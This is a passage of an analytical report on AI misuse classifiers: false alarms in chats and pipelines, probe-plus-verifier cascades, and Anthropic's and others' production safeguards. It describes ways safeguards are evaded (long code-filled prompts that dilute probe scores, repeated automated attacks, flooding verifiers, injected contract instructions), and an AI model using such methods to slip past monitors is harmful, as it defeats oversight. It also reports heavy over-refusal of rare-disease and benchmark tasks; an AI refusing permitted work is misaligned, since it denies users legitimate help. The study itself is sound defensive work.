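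*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) reports a similar problem in an audit of a mental-health chatbot, where a program used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to check the chatbot's behaviour by scoring transcripts. When the program reached GPT-5.2 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, the answers were cut short with the reason "content_filter", so the auditors had to call OpenAI directly.

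| | Chat | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds out | The user, at once | Perhaps nobody, until a result looks wrong |
| What can follow | Rewording, a weaker model, an appeal, a lost customer | A halt, a gap in the results, a retry loop, a weaker model |
| Usual cost | Minutes and some trust | Up to a whole run, or an unnoticed error |
| What reduces the cost | A clear notice and an easy way to retry | Code that checks for refusals and saves progress |

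A false alarm that ends an AI agent's run near its last step wastes nearly all the money and time spent on that run. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, tested agents on long professional computer tasks and found that one run costs \$3 to \$10 on average and takes from tens of minutes to hours. Fable 5 was more expensive. It cost \$953 and took 76 hours to run on the 67 easiest tasks, or about \$14 and a little over an hour per task.

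The best response depends on $F$, the harm done by a false alarm. In the running example, $L$ is 1,000 and the average flag has a 0.9% chance of being right, so refusing is better than allowing only while $F$ is below 9. If ending a run is ten times as bad as refusing one chat request, a service that can only refuse or allow should allow the flagged call.

But attackers also use pipelines. Heloir Yan describes an internal Anthropic test in which an automated attacker worked on a task for 400 turns, going back and starting again whenever the safeguards blocked it. If automation also lets an attacker do ten times as much harm, $L$ rises along with $F$ and the threshold doesn't change. The stronger reason to treat pipelines differently is that the delay from a second check matters less there, because nobody is watching the screen while it runs.

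### How the risk grows with the number of calls

A pipeline is also more likely than a chat to meet a false alarm in the first place, because it makes more calls. Let $a$ be the false-alarm rate per request and $n$ the number of harmless requests in a run. Each request has a probability of $1-a$ of getting through without a flag. If flags were independent of one another, all $n$ requests would get through with probability $(1-a)^n$, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be

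$$1-(1-a)^n$$

The table shows this for two rates. The first, 0.05%, is the share of live Claude queries that Anthropic's production-grade system flagged. The second is the rate in the running example.

| Harmless requests in the run | At 0.05% per request | At 0.1% per request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Almost nobody would notice the false-alarm rate in the first column in a chat of 10 requests, but it would interrupt about two in five runs of 1,000 calls. To interrupt only one run in a hundred, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%, a fiftieth of that rate.

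How much work is lost depends on whether the run can resume. Suppose a flag sends the program back to the beginning and every new attempt has a fresh chance of success. The expected number of calls needed to finish is then

$$\frac{(1-a)^{-n}-1}{a}$$

If each call has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, a program that restarts a 1,000-step job after every false alarm makes about 1,298 calls on average, 30% more than the job needs. A program that repeats only the flagged step makes $n/(1-a)$ calls on average, where $n$ is the number of steps and $a$ is the false-alarm rate. For the same job, that is 1,000.5 calls.

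### Why some tasks always fail and most never do

False alarms are not spread randomly across requests, although these calculations assume they are. Suppose 1% of runs deal with a sensitive topic, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the calls in those runs and none in the rest. The average rate is still 0.05%, but false alarms now interrupt almost every 1,000-call run on the sensitive topic and none of the others. When rates differ between runs, using the average in the formula overstates how many runs the detector interrupts and hides the fact that the same users are affected every time.

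Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 8.0% of the questions on a benchmark of specialist clinical images but 99.4% on RareBench, where the task is to name the most likely rare diseases from a patient's symptoms. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none of the RareBench cases.

Rewording the prompt made little difference. The original RareBench prompt told the model it was a decision support system assisting a specialist. When the team replaced this with a plain request for likely diagnoses and sent the 1,115 refused cases again, Fable 5 still refused 1,011. The disease mattered more. In the reworded run, Fable 5 refused 99.7% of the cases from a collection made up mostly of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, but only 48.8% of those from another collection, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper gives these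 as rates for the original prompt, but they match the 1,011 refusals in the second run.) Fable 5 also treated cases of the same disease differently, answering two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refusing the third.

Flags for cybersecurity also cluster. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models predict a software environment's response to an action, using 1,632 tasks drawn from code, business tools, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Fable 5 refused 80% of the tasks, Opus 5 refused 64%, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused 41%. Nearly all of these refusals came from Anthropic's safeguards against cyber harm, although security is not one of the benchmark's five domains. The other 16 models had no refusals by their providers.

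The rate is far lower on more ordinary work. In a test by Tessl, a company that sells tools for building software with AI agents, Fable 5 refused 26 agent tasks that Opus 4.8 finished, while both models completed 917. That is a refusal rate of about 3%.

Even within software engineering, nearly all the loss from safeguards can fall on one kind of task. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the model's scores before and after Anthropic re-released it with added safeguards. The pass rate fell from 61.3% to 59.3% on integration tasks and from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records. Mercor attributes the drop to the safeguards, but the change in pass rates doesn't show how many tasks the safeguards stopped.

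Many of the biology refusals resulted from policy rather than detector error, because Anthropic chose to divert most biology requests away from Fable 5. A researcher with a harmless question is hindered just as much either way. The published average is therefore a poor guide for someone building a pipeline, who would learn far more by running a few hundred of the pipeline's own documents through the model.

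### Rates per session and rates per request

Published rates are also hard to compare because they count different things, such as sessions or queries. According to Heloir Yan, Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could be as strict as a system that flags 0.05% of queries, even though the percentage is a hundred times higher. If flags were independent and every session had 100 queries, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.05% of queries. With 10 queries per session, it would mean about 0.5%, and with one query, 5%.

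The session figure is no easier to apply to a long run. If it came from chats of 10 requests each and flags were independent, a run of 1,000 calls would trigger at least one flag more than 99% of the time. But if all the flags came from biology sessions, a run that never touched biology would trigger none. The figure also includes correct flags, so it isn't a false-alarm rate even for sessions. A company needs to report how many requests a session contains and how the flags divide between topics to make a rate usable.

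*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. The safeguards flagged scientific work as cybersecurity or biology, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

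Fable 5 passed 22.8% of runs on the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. The diverted tasks were on different subjects and may have been harder, so the gap between the first two rates doesn't measure how much switching lowered the pass rate. The overall rate implies that only about 15% of the scored tasks were diverted. This doesn't fit the 35% well, so the evaluators probably counted refusals and scored tasks differently.

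Benchmark operators had to decide what to do with the refused tasks, and their choices moved the scores much more than most differences between models:

| Operator | How it treated refusals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Included the weaker model's answers in one blended score | Fable 5 ranked first, with fallbacks on about 8% of tasks |
| Vals AI | Published one score with fallback answers and one with refusals as failures | On graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% or 55.6% |
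| Okonkwo and colleagues | Published one score with refusals as failures and one without the refused questions | On medical exam questions, Fable 5 scored 79.7% or 96.6% |
| Saban and colleagues | Counted every refusal as a failure | Opus 5.5 scored 26.4%, or 44.9% of the tasks it answered |

The blended score best reflects what a customer with a working fallback receives. Counting refusals as failures shows how a pipeline performs without a fallback. Leaving out the refused questions shows how good the model is when it answers, but the result depends on which questions remain. The first two scores are more useful to a pipeline developer, preferably for their own subject. The choice of scoring method barely changed the overall Vals index (75.1% or 74.9%), even though it drastically affected the science score.

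### When a false alarm costs little

Some automated work can tolerate many false alarms. A program that screens contracts overnight can set a doubtful one aside and carry on with the rest. If someone releases it before anyone needs it, the false alarm causes only a delay. Suppose this delay is a hundredth as bad as refusing a chat request. With $F$ at 0.01 and $L$ still at 1,000, the threshold for holding an item falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, which is the invented service's base rate. The operator can therefore set the detector for high recall and hold anything even slightly more suspicious than average.

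The limit is usually the time it takes to review the held items. If the ToxicChat classifier from the first section kept its default false-alarm rate on a queue of 10,000 harmless documents, it would hold 670 of them. At a minute each, reviewing them would take a person about 11 hours. The usually minor delay also matters more if later steps need the held item, since the whole queue may then have to wait for it.

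A false alarm can do little harm in a chat too, if the response is mild. Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, displays a banner with a helpline when it detects a risk of suicide. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast detector, tuned for high recall, that flags possible signs of risk in the user's messages, and a slower language model that then checks them. If the second model confirms the risk, the banner appears and the conversation continues, under closer monitoring for up to five turns. Someone who is only talking about a crisis years ago may see a phone number they don't need, but Ash can still respond to what they said.

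The team, most of whom work for the company, audited 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A separate language model assessed each conversation four times. Clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations that this model had flagged but Ash's own risk detector had not, and confirmed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 of them. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80. In the other three, which involved self-injury, the user received none during that conversation.

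The audit also shows how false alarms affect reviewers with limited time. For the first 10,000 conversations, a single flag from the judge triggered a review. The psychologists read 276 conversations and found no sign of risk in 231. They couldn't keep up, so for the second 10,000 the team required flags in at least three of the four runs. The number of reviews fell to 68, of which 33 were false alarms. In a separate random sample of 600 conversations, the judge flagged 11 at this stricter setting and was right about six. That precision of 54.5% would be acceptable for a banner, but it means reviewers still spend almost half their time on false alarms.

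The main review covered only conversations that Ash's detector had not flagged, so it can't be used to estimate how often the banner appears without good reason. The case for a high-recall banner depends on each false alarm doing little harm, not on a measured false-alarm rate. The approach doesn't suit every kind of misuse, because a helpline can help the person at risk, but a warning notice does little to stop someone who is trying to build a weapon.

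### Designing a pipeline for false alarms

Since a refusal can be returned as a successful response, a pipeline's code has to check every response for one. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to base this check on `stop_reason`, because the accompanying details can be missing. When present, the details identify the classifier that blocked the request, such as "cyber" or "bio". The program can then send, for example, a biology flag to the laboratory's safety officer and a cybersecurity flag to the security team. Attackers can also learn from a stated reason which detector they triggered. Giving the reason still seems better for most services, because an attacker can often guess the topic anyway, while an honest developer without a reason can't tell a safety flag from a software fault.

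A fallback needs the same care. At Fable 5's launch, developers had to request it on every call, because no setting covered a whole account or session. Bricken and colleagues warn that the code behind retry buttons, and the code that continues after a tool has run, often builds its own requests and can leave the fallback out. The same can happen with subagents, which are extra copies of a model that each work on part of a task. If one subagent receives a refusal, only that one moves to the weaker model. Anthropic's built-in fallback also didn't cover its batch service at launch, so developers had to write overnight jobs that collected refused items and sent them to another model.

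The program should save its progress after each step, so that a flag makes it repeat only one step, not the whole run. Resuming is harder when the block arrives while the model is still writing, because the output may end in half a command to another piece of software, which the program must discard before it continues. The program should also keep a list of completed actions, or it may send the same email or place the same order twice when it resumes.

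After a flag, the program should pause the affected step and continue with whatever doesn't depend on it. Repeating an identical request is pointless unless the cause was temporary. For example, if the weaker model is overloaded, the API returns a refusal that names the model to retry directly. In other cases, the program can use the weaker model or leave the step for a person, depending on how much the quality of that step matters. A weaker model may be fine for summarising one paper in a thousand, but not for choosing the dose in an experiment. The program should record which model did the work. Bricken and colleagues recommend taking the name from the API's usage record, not the original request, because after a fallback the model that answered is not the one requested.

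Finally, the pipeline needs a named person who receives the held steps, each with the reason for the refusal and a link to the saved work. One held paper can wait until morning, but a sudden rise in refusals should alert that person at once. The company that runs the detector can change it at any time, so a pipeline that worked last month may stop even if its own code hasn't changed.

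## Adding a second check: how a cheap detector and an expensive verifier work together

A pipeline can hold a flagged step until morning, but someone in a chat expects an answer within seconds. The chat service therefore needs a quick way to tell the few correct flags from the many false ones. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens requests and a slower verifier checks the ones it flags.

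Kramár and colleagues trace the design to computer vision. *Rapid object detection using a boosted cascade of simple features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) showed that a first layer requiring little computation could reject the vast majority of negative examples and leave the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones. Looking for a face in a photograph is like looking for misuse in traffic, since nearly every patch of the picture contains no face, just as nearly every request is harmless.

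### What a second stage does to recall, false alarms and cost

A cascade of this kind stops a harmful request only if both stages flag it. Let $r_1$ and $f_1$ be the detector's recall and false-alarm rate, and $r_2$ and $f_2$ the verifier's. If the two stages make their errors independently, the rates multiply:

$$r = r_1 r_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2$$

In the running example, the detector flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones, while the verifier flags 95% and 2%. The cascade catches 85.5% of harmful requests and stops 0.002% of harmless ones. It catches fewer harmful requests than either stage would alone, but raises far fewer false alarms.

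The whole system's recall can't exceed the detector's, because the verifier checks only the requests that the detector flags. Even a perfect verifier would raise the service's recall only to 90%. Extra stages miss more harmful requests. If each of ten stages flagged 99% of the harmful requests that reached it and 30% of the harmless ones, about 90% of the harmful requests and six in a million of the harmless ones would be flagged at every stage.

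The computing cost per request is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the detector, $c_2$ the cost of the verifier and $e$ the share of requests that the detector escalates. In the invented service $e$ is about 0.1%. Even if the verifier needed 100 times as much computation as the detector, it would add only about 10% to the bill.

The service can also calculate its cost per confirmed harmful request. If a share $p$ of the escalated requests are harmful, the verifier examines an average of $1/p$ requests for each harmful one, at a cost of $c_2/p$. It catches only a share $r_2$ of the harmful requests it examines, so each confirmed case costs $c_2/(p r_2)$. If a check costs a hundredth as much as a false alarm and $p$ is 0.9%, that is about 1.2 units. Without the detector, $p$ would be the base rate of 0.001%, and each confirmed case would cost about 1,050 units, slightly more than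 the 1,000 units of harm from a miss.

The total cost of an average day, with errors still independent, shows what each arrangement is worth:

| Policy | Requests checked | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Cost of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Refuse every flagged request | 0 | 90 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check every flagged request | 10,090 | 85.5 | 200 | 14,800 |
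| Check every request | 10,000,000 | 95 | 200,000 | 305,000 |

Sending every request to the verifier stops the most misuse but is still three times as bad overall as having no safeguards. The checks account for only 100,000 of the 305,000 units. Most of the rest comes from the verifier's 2% false-alarm rate, which does little harm among 10,000 flagged requests but a great deal among 10 million ordinary ones. The detector therefore saves computation and also keeps most harmless users away from a verifier that would sometimes refuse them.

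After both checks, 85.5 of the 285.5 refused requests are harmful, a precision of about 30%. By the odds form of Bayes' rule in the first section, the verifier's flag multiplies the odds of harm by $r_2/f_2$, or 47.5, raising them from 9 in 1,000 to about 43 in 100. Most refusals are still wrong, but the service now refuses two or three harmless requests for every harmful one, instead of 111.

### How much the detector should pass on

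If a flag leads only to a check, the detector's mistakes become much cheaper. A false alarm that leads straight to a refusal costs one unit. One that leads to the verifier costs 0.01 for the check plus a 2% chance of a wrongful refusal, or 0.03 in all. The service can therefore set a much lower threshold and aim for high recall. Suppose the detector offers three settings:

| Detector's recall | Detector's false-alarm rate | Requests checked | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Cost of the day |
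|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 10,090 | 85.5 | 200 | 14,800 |
| 95% | 1% | 100,094 | 90.3 | 2,000 | 12,750 |
| 99% | 5% | 500,094 | 94.1 | 10,000 | 20,950 |

The middle setting is the best of the three. It sends ten times as many requests to the verifier as the strictest setting, but the extra checks are worth it because they stop about five more harmful requests a day. The loosest setting is worse than the middle one because it catches only four more and adds 8,000 wrongful refusals. If a miss were ten times as bad, though, the loosest setting would be the best.

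The detector can also refuse requests at the top of its scale, where its precision is highest, without sending them to the verifier. Suppose that, at the strictest setting, the top band of scores contains 30 of the 90 harmful requests and only 300 harmless ones. If the service sends this band to the verifier, it releases 1.5 harmful requests a day. If it refuses the whole band, it stops all 30 but wrongly refuses 294 more harmless requests than the verifier would. The day's cost falls from 14,800 to about 13,600. Precision in the band is only 9%, but that is well above the 1.9% at which refusing became better than checking in the earlier calculation.

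In Kramár and colleagues' two-stage system, the probe clears requests that score below its lower threshold and flags those that score above its upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to look for requests for help with cyberattacks, judges only the requests that score between the two.

To find the thresholds, the team started with the language model classifying every example in a validation set. They then reassigned examples to the probe from both ends of its score range, with the lowest scorers allowed and the highest flagged. At each step, they chose the end that added the least error per language-model call avoided. Reassigning examples can also reduce error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

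The cascade had its lowest error when the language model judged about 8% of cases, according to the main text, although an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. Sending more cases to the language model made the results worse. On the scale that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, Flash alone had a weighted test error of 2.04% and the selected probe alone had 2.64%. The best cascade had a lower error than either, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

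The saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The team trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation set, so another 100 starts might have produced a noticeably better or worse probe. The team urges caution about the apparent ranking.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a different rule to decide which cases need a second check. They were looking for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medical problems, rather than specifically for misuse. Their system ranks all cases by probe score, sends those nearest the median to a language model, and averages the two scores. With one mid-sized verifier, checking the 40% of cases nearest the median gave the same overall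 performance as using that verifier on every case.

The probe was too weak to act on alone. It caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model. The authors suggest that probes are more useful as a filter at false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, where they catch far more. Even a 20% rate would mean two million checks a day in the invented service, so this approach suits services with much less traffic or very cheap verifiers.

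The median rule doesn't work for rare misuse either. Half the cases in each test set were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly where the two groups meet. In the invented service, the median request is one of millions of harmless ones, and checking it again would be wasted effort. The uncertain cases lie in a narrow range near the top of the scale, so the service has to set its thresholds around that range.

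### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues describe how Anthropic moved from separate input and output detectors to a cascade that it considers ready for production. The team first replaced the two detectors with a single exchange classifier. It then put a smaller classifier in front of a large one, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. Each system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

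| System | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Traffic that reaches the second stage | High-risk findings | Red-team queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output detectors | 100% | no second stage | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | no second stage | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small first classifier | 27.8% | about 10% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
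| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | about 5.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost formula fits the last two rows well. In the older cascade, the first classifier examined all traffic and used about a third as much compute as the second. Measured in units of the second classifier's compute, each request took 0.33 for the first stage plus 0.10 for the second, or 0.43 in total. The probe uses almost no compute, so the newer cascade takes about 0.055 per request, roughly an eighth as much. The team reports the same eightfold reduction. The first stage accounted for 77% of the older cascade's compute, so a more efficient verifier would have saved very little.

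Cascading explains only part of the fall from 150% to 3.5%. Between the second and third systems, the team also switched to a newer, more efficient large classifier, and that change alone cut the compute required to a third.

In the final system, the probe runs throughout the model's answer. When its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines the exchange. The system then takes a weighted average of the two raw scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high. A high probe score can therefore lead to a refusal even when the classifier's score is inconclusive.

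The system escalated 5.5% of a month's traffic to the second stage and would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it checked. The probe would have been unusable if everything it escalated had been refused instead. At the same escalation rate, the invented service would run 550,000 second-stage checks a day.

The newest system's refusal rate is lower than the oldest system's but slightly higher than those of the two systems in between. The last step therefore made the safeguards need much less computation but didn't reduce refusals. The paper's headline comparison is with 0.38%, the rate Anthropic published for its earlier design. The team's rebuilt version of that design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement over that version is much smaller. The four rates also come from different periods and models, so a difference of a hundredth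 of a percentage point may mean little.

The red-team counts are too small to rank the systems. A high-risk finding is an attack that succeeded on more than five of eight test questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The final system had one such finding in 198,000 queries. At the oldest system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 findings on average. If findings are independent, the chance of seeing one or none at that rate is about 12%, so the result is only modest evidence that the final system is safer than the oldest. It is no evidence that the final system is safer than the older cascade, because at the older cascade's rate the chance would be about 50%.

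The tests also differed. The team replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two cascades, and the systems guarded different Claude models. In about 1,700 hours, nobody in the final round found a single attack that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the older cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

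### What the first stage should look for

The first tier of OpenAI's biology safeguards is a fast classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which Cunningham and colleagues quote. A slower monitor that reasons about the content then judges whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

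A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, so a topic filter can have very high recall, but it also escalates requests from everyone who works on the topic. Suppose 3% of all requests in the invented service concern biology, including all the harmful ones, and the filter flags every biology request. The verifier then examines 300,000 requests a day, and the total cost is about 14,000, slightly less than when it checks the original detector's flags. However, the service wrongly refuses 6,000 people instead of 200, and all 6,000 have questions about biology.

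OpenAI reported 84% for the monitor on one test set when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. If that is the monitor's recall, the two tiers together would have caught at most 84% of such cases, and fewer if the topic filter missed any. We can't tell from this figure what share of the monitor's flags were correct, because that depends on how much harmless biology the service handles.

OpenAI has since added safeguards for cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a "layered safety stack" for a coding model that the company treats as highly capable in that field, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extends the approach to a general-purpose model. A topic filter is likely to be less efficient here than in biology because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, requests for help with attacks closely resemble common defensive work and somewhat resemble everyday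 programming. A filter for anything related to security could escalate a large part of a coding tool's traffic.

The first stage can also be a capable model. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), of the contract-review software company Ivo AI, looked for text planted in legal contracts to manipulate an AI system reviewing them. On the company's own contracts, eleven small specialised detectors had false-alarm rates from zero to 92%, and those with few false alarms generally missed most of the planted text.

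The team then had Claude Haiku 4.5 read each contract and sent only the ones it flagged to the stronger and more expensive Claude Opus 4.8. This cost 6.5 times less than having Opus read every contract, and only 0.02 cents more per contract than using Haiku alone. The two models together caught 90% of the planted instructions, and the second check did not lower this rate. They raised no false alarms on untouched contracts.

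Some contracts contained a harmless sentence asking any AI reviewer to include the contract's date in its summary. Haiku flagged 80% of these contracts, and Opus cleared every one. The team also tried using Haiku without Opus and counting only flags with at least 95% confidence. Haiku still flagged 65% of these contracts, and its recall on planted instructions fell to 84.4%. Adding a different model fixed the false alarms, but raising the threshold couldn't fix most of them because Haiku was confident in its wrong answers.

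Some planted text gives no instructions and only claims that lawyers have already settled a question. Opus caught fewer of these claims than Haiku did, so as a verifier it would reject some correct flags. The test was also small, with 60 contracts for each kind of planted text. If the finding of no false alarms also rests on 60 contracts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

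The multiplication at the start of this section assumes that the detector and the verifier make errors independently, which is rarely quite true. In the invented service, the effect on recall is small. The detector catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests, and the verifier would miss 5 of the 100 if it checked them all. The cascade stops 90 requests if the detector also missed all 5 of those, and 85 if the detector caught all 5.

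False alarms are a much bigger worry. The verifier wrongly stops 2% of harmless requests in general, but it receives only those that already looked suspicious to the detector. If it wrongly stopped every harmless request it received, the service would refuse 10,000 people a day by mistake instead of 200, and the second check would achieve nothing. With recall unchanged, checking is cheaper than refusing every flagged request only while the verifier wrongly confirms fewer than about 54% of the detector's false alarms. A service should measure its verifier on harmless requests that the detector has flagged, because a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic will probably be too low.

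Stages that work differently are less likely to share mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. The scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, which takes more compute. The team chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the pair with the probe.

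McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar effect with a verifier that was worse than their probe. Adding a one-billion-parameter language model still improved the results, presumably because it made different mistakes. A single word could mislead their probe. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the team removed the word "emergency". A verifier that uses the context of the whole sentence should easily classify such a question as low-stakes.

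Adding a weak first stage can even make a system more accurate than a strong verifier alone. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested several cheap first stages with their largest model as the second stage. Some of these cascades slightly outperformed the largest model alone. They suggest this is because a lenient first stage removes many harmless requests that the large model would have flagged by mistake, but few of the harmful ones. The best first stages also cut the cost to less than a tenth of that of running the largest model alone.

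The team warns that this advantage may disappear against attackers. The harmful requests in a test set are fixed, but an attacker can keep trying different requests until one gets past the weaker stage and so never reaches the stronger one. The formula's $r_1$ then becomes the detector's recall on whatever attackers have learned to send, rather than its average recall.

Kramár and colleagues' selected Gemini probe missed 42.5% of the prompts written by an automated attacker, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Flash could catch a prompt the probe missed only if the probe had scored it high enough to send it to Flash.

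Long inputs caused even worse failures. The team hid harmful requests in prompts full of computer code, up to about a million tokens long. A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks, because a few high scores hardly change the average over so many tokens. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 88%. If the missed attacks also scored too low to trigger a second check, a cascade using that probe could catch at most 12% of all the attacks, however good its verifier.

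Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves that problem but causes false alarms, because one high-scoring token among a million harmless ones is enough to flag the prompt. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe averages scores over ten-token windows and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although the team had trained it only on short prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

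### Waiting for the verdict

A second check delays only the requests that the detector escalates. If the verifier takes two seconds and the detector escalates 5.5% of requests, the average delay is about a tenth of a second, but the escalated requests each take the full two seconds longer and the other 94.5% are not delayed at all. The same users are often delayed repeatedly, because flags cluster by topic.

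When the verifier is checking a prompt, the service can hide some of this delay, as with a single detector, by letting the main model start its answer in the meantime. If the verifier confirms the flag, the service only has to discard the draft.

When the detector flags an answer that the user is already reading, the service can hold the rest back until the verifier finishes, which makes the answer freeze partway through, or keep showing text and cut it off if the verifier confirms the flag. If text keeps appearing at 50 tokens a second, a two-second check lets the user see another 100 tokens. That does little damage if a harmful answer needs several pages of detail to be useful, as it may, but it is enough to reveal a password or address. Holding the text is safer for secrets like these, and for pipelines, where nobody is watching the words appear.

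Probes can score each token as the model produces it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a separate classifier always lags by at least the time it needs to process the text once. A probe used as the first stage can therefore keep up with the answer, and only an escalation causes a pause.

Continuous scoring also gives the system many chances to raise a false alarm. If a detector scored an answer 40 times, with an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm each time, about 0.4% of harmless answers would trigger one. In practice, neighbouring scores are similar, so the figure would be lower. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the problem by smoothing the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single odd word can't trigger the second stage. They also train the probe to give low scores to the harmless beginning of an answer that later turns harmful. Otherwise it would learn to give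 high scores to ordinary openings.

### When flags arrive faster than the verifier can handle them

The cost formula uses a constant $e$, but the number of flags can jump within minutes. News of a software vulnerability may prompt thousands of people to ask about it, an update to the guarded model may shift the probe's scores, or an attacker may send borderline requests on purpose.

The invented service averages about seven flags a minute. Suppose its verifier can handle ten a minute, about 40% more than the average load, and a surge brings twelve. The queue then grows by two requests every minute. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting and the newest will wait 12 minutes, which is too long for a live conversation.

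The service has to decide in advance what happens to a flagged request when no verifier is free. Allowing it is the worst default, because an attacker could then get past the second check by flooding it with requests. Refusing also does less harm overall, unless a surge consists almost entirely of harmless requests. With 90 harmful requests a day among the flags, there would have to be more than 90,000 false alarms a day before allowing did less harm. Having a weaker model answer in the meantime may be better than either refusing or allowing.

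If the verifier can handle only some of the flags, the service should use it on the least suspicious ones, whose senders are more likely to be innocent, and refuse the highest-scoring requests without a check. A check is most useful near the 0.1% threshold between allowing and refusing, and the average flag is well above that threshold.

Ordinary software faults can have the same effect as a surge. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could allow the safeguards to be bypassed, and they recommend testing the system end to end. A cascade has more parts that can fail than a single classifier does. One fault that is easy to overlook occurs when the verifier times out and returns nothing, and the rest of the system treats the missing result as a clean one.

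### A person as the verifier

A person could also do the second check. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a service could pay for human review with the money it saves by using probes. None of these studies tests people and models on the same flags, so a comparison between them has to rest mainly on cost, speed and the kinds of mistakes each is likely to make.

People cost too much to be the only verifier in a large service. Reviewing the detector's 10,090 daily flags at three minutes each would take 504 hours, so the service would need 63 people working eight-hour days. Since only one flag in 112 is correct, reviewers would spend about five and a half hours finding each harmful request. People are also too slow to check requests during a live chat, even with no queue.

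A service also cannot assume that people are more accurate. When McKenzie and colleagues checked the labels that OpenAI's GPT-4o had given their data, human annotators broadly agreed with the model, in some cases more than with one another. Their category was vague, and reviewers with a clear policy on weapons or hacking should be more consistent. But reviewers who see mostly false alarms also become less careful. Heimann and colleagues recommend that a detector used in contract review alert a lawyer instead of blocking the review, but warn that too many false alarms would weaken that safeguard. They did not measure the effect, though Axelsson described the same problem in control rooms decades earlier.

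If a better model had similar training to the detector, both may misclassify the same unusual request, while a human specialist is more likely to make different mistakes. A biologist, for example, can recognise a standard laboratory method that both models flagged. But human review intrudes more on privacy than a model's review does, because somebody at the company reads a private conversation, and 111 times out of 112 that conversation is innocent.

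Human review therefore works better after the model than in place of it. In the running example, about 285 cases remain each day after the second stage, and about 30% of them are harmful. Two reviewers could read them all in a working day, which comes to about ten minutes of reading for each harmful request among them. The service would already have refused these requests, so no user is waiting for an answer during the review. The reviewers can reverse the roughly 200 wrongful refusals, tell the users, and decide whether any of the accounts deserves something harsher than a refusal.

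## Choosing between refusal and a weaker model

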